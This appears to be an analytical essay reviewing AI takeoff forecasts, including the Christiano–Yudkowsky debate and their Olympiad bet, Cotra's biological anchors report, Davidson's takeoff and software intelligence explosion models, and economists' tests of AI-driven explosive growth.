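Events could most easily settle the disagreement about where advanced AI would come from. Christiano distinguished an innovation, which a few people can make in a neglected area, from an industry, where many well-funded competitors have already taken the easy gains. Innovations can jump ahead of the trend, but he thought they start small and become more like industries as they become important. Yudkowsky thought that AI able to end the world could be "a weird prototype" developed outside the main work of a trillion-dollar industry, just as the Wright brothers developed their aeroplane apart from most spending on transport. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on advanced AI coming from an industry instead, and Christiano agreed that it depended on something like that.

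They tested the idea on the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players, and Yudkowsky considered this a clear break in the trend. In a discussion with him and Cotra, Christiano tried to measure the break with Elo ratings, which score players by their results against one another. Earlier Go programs had gained about 200 points a year. AlphaGo's strongest successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years' progress at the old rate, made in about five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years, up from his estimate of five or six at the start of the discussion.

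That is a large concession. Christiano explained that small teams or single programmers had written the earlier programs, so a big laboratory could make rapid progress just by trying. He did not expect this in a field where companies were already spending all they could. His explanation is plausible, but it makes his forecast of gradual progress depend on a forecast of investment. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

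In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a second example, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. By one estimate, it needed about a quarter as much practice as the program it was based on. Yudkowsky thought that a jump of this size, if real, contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano answered that learning these games so quickly had little economic value, that few people had worked on it, and that methods had probably been improving two- to fourfold each year anyway. He would have given such a result a probability of roughly 10%, so one example could count only slightly against his view. He said that a major commercial application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge it.

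Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying history had surprised people like Christiano, but wouldn't say in advance what would surprise them next. The complaint was fair. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if the coding model Codex stagnated for five years or if it took over programming in two, so neither outcome would be much evidence for his view.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky named some events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model. But he could win bets on these events only if the world ended before they happened. The two men eventually settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet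 with Eliezer*.

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. They staked only credit as forecasters, not money. Christiano had started lower and raised his figure after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. In some years four solved problems are enough for gold, and the problems might happen to suit a machine. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition replied to the post that a program for geometry alone could earn 14 of the 42 points. In the same post, Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years.

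In July 2024 a DeepMind system reached the silver standard, one point short of gold, though it took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had scored 35 points within the time limits, exactly the threshold for gold. The definition of success was still a little unclear, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025 and Christiano of a system built before that summer's contest. Christiano explained his criterion on the page of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a public prediction market on the bet. The market was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged success, and Christiano did.

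Christiano was right about the hardest problem, but only because of how he had defined it. Both AIs in 2025 solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. In 2024, however, DeepMind's system had solved the sixth problem, which nearly all the human contestants failed to solve. Under Christiano's rule, the third problem counted as the hardest that year, because it was in combinatorics and the sixth was in algebra. He had warned that a mechanical definition of "hardest" wasn't a good one.

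Yudkowsky gave an AI winning the gold medal a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the win favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 16/8, or 2. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, at 67% to 33%. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and that person's trust in him would have risen only from 50% to 52%. Christiano described the two outcomes as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky and an eighth of a bit for himself.

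Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought a gold medal unlikely, as did panels of experts and superforecasters. Christiano's Brier score was 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.71, both much worse than a 50% forecast would have received. A commenter who forecast 30% under the terms of the bet gained nearly as much on Yudkowsky as Yudkowsky gained on Christiano.

How much a gold medal should change belief in the two theories is a separate question from how much it should change trust in the two forecasters. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The first change implies that he thought a gold medal was 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was going to be hard than if it wasn't. The second implies that he thought it was twice as likely if transformative AI was going to arrive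 by 2040 than if it wasn't. He said his probabilities would rise somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

He also gave good reasons to learn very little from the bet. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and both men had thought about the question only briefly. One commenter suggested a ratio of about 1.05, which would move a reader from 50% to 51%. Christiano accepted that a factor of two was too strong as advice to others and moved it to a footnote.

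On the speed of takeoff, the smaller figure looks closer to the truth. The bet was about when an AI would win gold, so a win by 2025 is good evidence for shorter timelines. But a sudden takeoff means that abilities arrive abruptly, and here a silver medal came a year before the gold. The winning systems were also language models from two of the best-funded laboratories in the world, the kind of place where Christiano had expected important advances to happen, though he had expected them later.

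### What later progress has tested

In 2025 a commenter on the bet's page wrote that they had lost track of the models behind the disagreement, and that people had conflated slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The history of language models since 2021 fits his view that progress would be smooth better than his view that it would be slow.

Christiano predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and so on until they sped up programming a great deal. That is roughly what happened. But he guessed that income from Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which gives less than $160 million by 2025. Late that year, Anthropic reported that annualized revenue from its coding tool had reached $1 billion six months after general release. A supporter of Yudkowsky could call that a jump, though it happened in a crowded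 market, and programmers were already using the company's earlier models.

The crowding itself also favours Christiano. In 2021 he estimated that language modelling was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry, and said that anything close to transformative AI would have far more work behind it. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, mostly on language models. Yudkowsky had said that a world with trillions of dollars invested in AI was "pretty darn prohibited" by his model, though he could imagine a rush of investment leading directly to powerful AI. So far the most capable systems have come from the area attracting the most investment.

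Christiano was less successful in predicting that competitors would erode the margin of the chip maker Nvidia, which he thought sold its processors at ten times their cost. Yudkowsky had remarked that such a lasting lead didn't fit Christiano's view of competitive industries. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's gross margin was 75%. One company can evidently stay far ahead in a field where everyone can see the profits, although a lead in chips is far short of one AI project overpowering the world.

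Nobody has yet tested the most important part of the dispute, because people still direct AI research and no AI improves itself without them. Christiano predicts smooth progress before AI reaches that point, but Yudkowsky's chain reaction also allows it. Such progress therefore favours Christiano only to the extent that Yudkowsky's view made earlier jumps likely, and Yudkowsky mostly declined to say how likely they were.

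World output growth hasn't sped up either, and is still about 3% a year. The shorter the timelines, the harder this is to reconcile with a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it. If the first one-year doubling began in 2032, a four-year doubling would have to begin by 2028, with growth averaging 19% a year over those four years. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that if upheaval came as early as 2025, some of the important assumptions behind his own forecast would have failed and he wouldn't put much stock in it. By November 2026, he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

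## The biological anchors forecast and compute-based takeoff models

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff mainly through comparisons with chimpanzees, nuclear reactors and other industries. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when advanced AI would arrive. Like Kurzweil, she compared the growth of computing power with the amount a brain needs. But Kurzweil had asked when $1,000 would buy enough computing power to run a brain. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train an AI as capable as a brain, which takes far more computation because the system has to work through an enormous number of examples.

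Ajeya Cotra's method gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, which most people in the field now consider much too late. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson extended it to estimate how fast takeoff would be.

### From a brain to a date

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked readers not to share the main graphics widely, because the conclusions weren't Open Philanthropy's official view and might contain errors. The report forecasts "transformative" AI. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Her procedure has four steps:

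1. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, and give each possible amount a probability.
2. Lower the requirement every year as algorithms improve.
3. Project the largest training run anyone could afford, from the falling price of computing and rising budgets.
4. For each year, add up the probabilities of all the amounts that are by then within reach.

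The biological anchors are the comparisons Cotra used in the first step. One possible anchor is the computation a person's brain does as they grow up. But a commenter on one of her later posts estimated that a 30-year-old's brain has done about 10²³ calculations, and OpenAI had already used three times as many to train GPT-3, which was far less capable than a person.

Other anchors therefore assume an AI of roughly the brain's size and estimate how much computation it would take to train. That depends on how long the AI must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well, which might be a second for a simple task and years for a long project. Going from one second to one year multiplies the computation needed by about 30 million. The most extreme anchor counts every calculation in every animal's brain throughout evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra gave the anchors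 a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

The biological anchors forecast was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. These are dates by which someone could afford to train such an AI, so the AI itself might come somewhat later.

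David Schneider-Joseph found a weakness in the first step that Alexander had not heard before and shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet she applied it to the algorithms of 2020. Even at the slow rate of progress she assumed, twenty years of better algorithms would improve efficiency by a factor of about 250.

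### The 2022 revision

Two years later Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* she gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036.

Her main reason was that she no longer thought the AI needed to do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting AI could work out how to automate the rest. If people alone needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Programming also gives quick feedback, so an AI that automates AI research might not need the expensive training on long tasks.

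Some evidence pointed the other way, such as companies finding fewer profitable uses for language models than Cotra had expected. She also described social pressure on her forecast. Critics constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most economists would probably have called them too short.

### Critics on both sides

In 2021 Yudkowsky criticized the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written largely as invented dialogues. It begins with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected human-level AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that such estimates are very weak evidence of when AI will arrive, because engineers don't build minds the way evolution did. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late. If the known methods would take until the 2050s, he expected researchers to find one that needed less compute before then.

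One could defend the calculation as an upper limit, a date by which brute force would work even if nobody had a better idea. Yudkowsky replied that this limit might not be reliable either, because people who don't know how to build AI could waste more computation than Cotra had allowed for. That is a good objection to treating 2052 as a best estimate, but it doesn't by itself justify an earlier date. He based his case for an earlier date on his own view of how AI would develop.

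Other critics thought the inputs were too weak to support any particular date. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He also pointed out that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image recognition, and that she admitted spending less time on this forecast than on any other main input. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, thought the model's forecasts were overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges.

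The main criticism in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* is of the report's "ecumenical" approach, which gives every anchor some weight. This makes sense if the anchors are rival theories and one of them is right, but if they are all rough measurements of the same quantity, the more precise ones should count for much more.

### What the report got wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He used figures from John Crox's 2025 post *Takeoff speeds update*, which compared the forecasts with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. "Effective compute" is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

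| Yearly growth, largest training runs | Cotra's forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | About 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra forecast hardware prices and spending well, when few people foresaw the enormous data centres that companies have since built. Most of her error was in estimating algorithmic progress. The gap in effective compute between GPT-3 and the AI she was forecasting was about a trillionfold. Closing it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only her figure for algorithms gives 13 years.

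Cotra's source, a study of image recognition programs, found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to about two and a half years because she thought progress would be harder on a broad task than on a narrow test that researchers could aim at directly. The measured rate is a halving every seven or eight months. Her adjustment therefore made the error worse, though the study's original figure was also far too slow. Alexander explains that the study tracked an old and fairly easy task, on which researchers had already made the easiest gains.

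He is less worried about the anchors, because the highest and lowest cancel out and removing them barely changes the result. He adds that the choice between seconds and years of feedback makes little difference across twelve orders of magnitude. This understates the effect, since the choice alone spans more than seven of the twelve. He acknowledges that the cancellation may have been luck.

On current evidence, Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was too late, but progress has not required the new kind of AI he expected. Deep learning, the method Cotra had assumed, improved faster than she expected. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Hobbhahn's criticism looks better than either view, because a wide range for algorithmic progress would have made early dates more probable without requiring anyone to know the true rate.

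The measured inputs still don't prove what the right date is. No AI has met Cotra's definition, and her trillionfold gap remains a guess.

### Davidson's model of takeoff speed

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's mental work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of it. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year if they gave it priority. AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

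Davidson's interval ends at human-level AI, where takeoff in the usual sense begins. He expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year.

His calculation divides a distance by a speed. He guessed that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. He then refined the estimate in stages:

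| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| Detailed model, with no help from AI | 12 years |
| Detailed model, with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

The last figure is lower partly because many runs assume that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In the middle 80% of the runs, takeoff lasts between about ten months and twelve and a half years. The model gives a median date of 2043 for human-level AI, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gives.

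The distance between AI that could do a fifth of today's work and AI that could do all of it is the hardest input to defend. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains. An AI three times as large might need just ten times the training, which companies could supply quickly. But people have probably automated more than 80% of the mental work of 1700, mostly in farming, with methods that didn't help automate the rest. AI could similarly do a fifth of today's work long before it could do everything. Davidson concedes that the comparison with chimpanzees treats intelligence as a single scale, and language models have been much better at some tasks than at others that people find equally hard.

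In this model, a shorter timeline also means a faster takeoff. When Davidson assumed that human-level AI would need 10³¹ calculations with 2020 algorithms instead of 10³⁶, his estimate of the chance that takeoff would last less than a year rose from about 25% to 40%. If AI is easy to build, the distance is smaller, and companies can still speed up by devoting more of the world's chips to one training run.

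Alexander reports that Epoch's data move the model's date to 2030, "which matches the current vibes", but in Crox's post the data alone move full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research, which cut the computation needed for full automation several thousandfold and brought the date to late 2028. Crox's central scenario, which also allows for slower growth in spending, has full automation in 2027 or 2028. The mean is 2030 once a faster scenario (2026) and a slower one (2035) are included. Crox admits that the 2.5% assumption, which accounts for roughly half of the shift from 2040 to late 2028, is hard to support with data.

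### When software improves itself fast enough

Davidson's model includes growth in hardware. A more extreme possibility is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Whether this would speed up or fizzle out depends on two numbers, which appear in a standard growth equation used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and elsewhere:

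growth rate of A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software and R is research effort. λ measures how much adding researchers helps, given that they partly duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ/β exceeds 1.

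Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of software takes six months. Each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before if λ is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if λ is 0.8.

| Doubling | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 21 months |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years, so something the equation leaves out must eventually stop the process. A λ above 1 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. But a λ of 1 and a β of 0.8 produce exactly the same sequence.

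Researchers estimate λ/β from history by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. If software doubles every six months while research effort doubles every year, the ratio is 2. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, put the doubling time of software at about six months and concluded that software was probably growing faster than the research effort behind it. The six-month figure is a compromise between eight months for the efficiency of training language models and about four months for the efficiency of running them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports later estimates of the ratio by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research.

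*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. It can make an existing AI cheaper to run, and it can let AI take over research tasks that previously only people could do. Efficiency alone grew at 0.92 and research input at 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, so a modest measurement error could put the ratio below 1. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an AI Futures Project model that includes a feedback loop of this general kind.

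### Whether experiments would run short of hardware

All these estimates may overstate how much researchers contributed, because the hardware used for experiments grew along with the number of AI researchers. If hardware caused much of the progress, adding many automated researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve much less than the estimates imply. Ho and Whitfill correct for this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, by assigning two thirds of research input to computing power and one third to thinking. Doubling the thinking alone then raises research input by only 26%. This cuts the effective ratio to about a third of its earlier value, which is below 1.

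Even that formula sets no upper limit on the pace of progress. Other writers for Epoch AI argued for a harder bottleneck, based on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, progress has a maximum speed however many AI researchers there are. Davidson calculated these speeds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving computing power and thinking equal weight:

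| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |

Epoch's example was an estimate of 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Davidson doubted that this applied to AI research. Such studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would increase that ratio many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. When eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every colleague were as good as the best, their median answer was six times. Davidson found it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers could do no better than that, since they could also design better experiments and stop failing ones early.

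A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected to the formula itself. If the only person working on AI today were Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal employee, the formula would limit billions of superintelligences to a fixed multiple of Bob's pace, which the commenter considered absurd. The maximum speed therefore means little unless one knows how short of researchers the field already is. Davidson partly accepted this argument.

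His best reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company could run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which would grow too. Davidson pointed out that the number of such experiments the world has enough computing power to run has fallen sharply over ten years, because the biggest training runs have grown faster than the total supply, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down.

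Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that research labor can replace computing power quite easily. But the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computation, the estimate fell to about zero, which implies that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

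Both results rest on 27 data points. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, whereas Davidson says it fell. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Neither estimate should be relied on much, but their disagreement shows that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

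Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that his team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computation to discover and test. This is some evidence against Davidson's hope that AI researchers could learn what they need from small experiments. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still described the evidence on computing power as mixed, and found no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs that last for months, would hold back progress.

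Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year on the same hardware. That is about five years of progress at recent rates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. These estimates are consistent with each other, but they share an author and are largely judgments about the same uncertain inputs.

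Ho and Whitfill think researchers would learn more from experiments than from further modelling. For example, a company could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each team improves its algorithms. AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, but they have been adding chips at the same time, so those measurements can't show how much software would improve without the extra chips.

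## Economists' tests and the case for slow diffusion

Even if AI could improve its own software without more chips, the wider economy might not speed up as much. Computing has improved enormously for decades while economic growth in rich countries has stayed roughly constant. Economists have asked what would have to change for better computers to cause explosive growth, and whether that change has begun.

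### When computing can replace everything else

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. He argued that this need not affect overall growth much, because people need goods other than computation, such as food. Most goods also take labour, energy and materials, so progress in computing matters only as far as computing can replace those inputs.

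As in the dispute over whether AI research would run short of chips, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing halves. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses might buy three times as much computing, so they spend 50% more on it than before and it becomes a larger part of the economy. If the elasticity is below 1, they might buy only one and a half times as much, so they spend 25% less and computing becomes a smaller part.

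Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and computers that improve by 10% a year. Growth is modest for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year, even though the owners of capital receive nearly all the income. With an elasticity below 1, the same progress in computing eventually stops affecting growth, which then depends on the scarce inputs.

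### Seven tests on American data

If the United States were on the explosive path, several statistics should already have been moving in particular directions. Nordhaus checked seven of them:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | A slightly shrinking share, which lowers growth by about 0.1 points a year | Negative |
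| Productivity growth speeds up | An average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, drifting down | Negative |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate, relative to wages | Down 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
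| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

Nordhaus counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital receives about 80% of income, which on the recent trend would happen around 2100. The share of information in the capital stock would take more than a century to get that high. A forum post titled *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the 2021 journal version of his paper, with the same conclusion that a singularity would not happen before 2100.

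Even the two positive results are weak. Nordhaus noted that housing or faulty measurement might explain much of the rise in capital's share. More than half of the increase in intellectual property came from research and development in all fields, not just computing. Computers and other information equipment fell from 4.5% of the capital stock in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had objected that official statistics missed most of what Silicon Valley produced. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology, and that any gains from it would show up in their output. He made two rough estimates of the growth missed in the remaining share, which consumers bought, and found both negligible, but his working paper contains arithmetic errors. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of the economy. If statisticians underestimated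 its improvement by 10% a year, they would miss 0.25 percentage points of growth a year, not the 0.025 he wrote. His assumptions about the value of free time online give about $400 billion a year, not the $135 billion he wrote. With both errors corrected, the missing growth is around 0.35 points a year. That is large compared with productivity growth of 1.3%, but too small to hide an economy accelerating towards 20% growth.

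A more serious limitation is that the tests measure how well computers replaced people and materials in the past. Computers before 2015 mostly needed someone to operate them, so an elasticity below 1 is unsurprising. AI that could do the operator's job might raise the elasticity. Nordhaus accepted that this was decisive. He thought a singularity would require AI that could also care for patients, read bedtime stories and change flat tyres, and he recommended rerunning the tests as the data changed.

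### From 30% a year to 0.66% in a decade

Tom Davidson started from that possibility in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), two years before he built his model of takeoff speed. He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, a rate at which the world economy doubles in under three years. He relied partly on the hyperbolic models of world output, and thought AI workers could restore the feedback loop in those models. He also found that standard models of growth since 1900, which lack that loop, typically produce explosive growth too if machines can replace workers well enough.

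Davidson put the chance of developing AI of that kind this century at more than 30%. If it arrived, he put the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three, which made the overall chance more than 10%. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow, because the number of researchers depends on the population, which is growing more slowly.

These odds were far from most economists' views. In the survey Davidson cited, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth figures only for the twentieth century, and had not asked about explosive growth or AI. One objection to Davidson's forecast is that no large economy has ever grown by 30% a year. He replied that the same reasoning would have failed before, because world growth reached about 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% after 1900, both far above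 any earlier rate. This is a good answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth because it is unprecedented, but it gives no reason to expect growth that fast.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, put the odds of explosive growth higher. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, they reviewed nine objections and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it on its own. Taking the objections together, they put the chance of explosive growth at about even. In the introduction, this is the chance that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen this century, but in the discussion it is the chance of explosive growth if nearly complete automation happens. The second claim is weaker and fits their argument better, because they spend little time on when such AI will arrive.

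One of their arguments doesn't depend on faster technological progress. They estimated that if the brain does 10¹⁵ calculations per second and AI could match its efficiency, the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested a fifth of its output, as Western countries have done, could then add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, the hardware costs $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But the price of computing was halving every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out robots and assumes that buying chips for hundreds of millions of AI workers wouldn't raise the price of chips.

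In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied the fraction of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. According to MIT Sloan, he expected businesses to be able to use AI profitably for only about 5% of tasks in that time. Together, the two figures imply an average saving of about 13% on those tasks. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the gain in output as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. US output has grown by about 3% a year since 1947.

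Acemoglu's estimate is compatible with Davidson's, because Acemoglu was forecasting one decade of partial automation and Davidson was asking what would happen if AI could do everything. But Acemoglu's estimate depends on the assumption that AI could profitably do only 5% of tasks. If it could profitably do 50%, with the same average saving, the same multiplication would give 6.6%. The estimate also counts only the gains from making existing tasks cheaper, so it leaves out any growth from AI inventing new products or speeding up research.

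World growth of about 3% a year is consistent with Acemoglu's estimate but is only weak evidence for it, because an extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year would be too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

### The task that nobody automates

Much of the gap between 0.66% and explosive growth depends on what happens to the tasks that AI can't do. Suppose an economy produces only houses, each of which takes 50 hours of design and 50 hours of construction. If AI makes design ten times faster, a house takes 55 hours, so once some designers have retrained as builders, the same workforce produces 1.8 times as many houses. If design becomes a hundred times faster, a house takes 50.5 hours and output is 1.98 times the original. Even if design takes no time, output only doubles unless construction also gets faster.

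In that example nothing can make up for an hour of construction. In practice a cleverer design might need fewer hours on site, and the easier such substitutions are, the higher the ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for it, which simplifies to:

maximum increase in output = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here f is the fraction of tasks that AI can't do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which must be below 1. The formula assumes that the supply of AI for the other tasks is unlimited and that workers can move to the tasks it can't do.

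| Elasticity between tasks | Half the tasks remain | A quarter remain | A tenth remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the houses) | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 0.33 | 2.8 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 0.50 | 4 times | 16 times | 100 times |
| 0.71 | 11 times | 128 times | 3,200 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu use this to answer the objection that people will always want human therapists, teachers or chess players. They think people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of today's tasks and that an elasticity of 0.7 is realistic, in which case output could still rise at least a thousandfold. But they admit they have no good information about how many tasks would remain, and the studies they cite for the elasticity measured how machinery replaces labour in today's economy. The assumption of unlimited AI is also generous, since by their own estimate the world's computing hardware in 2023 could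 have run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the American workforce.

How fast output rises towards the ceiling matters as much as the ceiling itself. A hundredfold increase averages more than 30% a year only if it happens within about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu's best reply to people who expect slow automation is that the growth would come mostly at the end. Suppose AI takes over 1% of today's tasks every year for a century, with an elasticity of 0.5:

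| Tasks automated | Growth from automation that year |
|---|---|
| From 0% to 1% | 2% |
| From 50% to 51% | 4% |
| From 80% to 81% | 11% |
| From 90% to 91% | 23% |
| From 95% to 96% | 56% |

Each newly automated task frees workers for the few that are left, and those few limit output. Growth first passes 30% in year 93. If the last tenth of tasks could never be automated, growth would peak at 21% and then fall. The case for explosive growth under slow automation therefore depends heavily on automating the last few tasks, the ones economists know least about.

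This pattern is also a problem for Nordhaus's tests, which are designed to detect an economy in which computing steadily takes over because the elasticity is above 1. They could miss one in which human bottlenecks hold growth back until AI removes the last of them. In the house example, once design becomes free, builders' wages make up the entire price of a house, so capital's share of income wouldn't rise until machines could do the building too.

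### AI as normal technology

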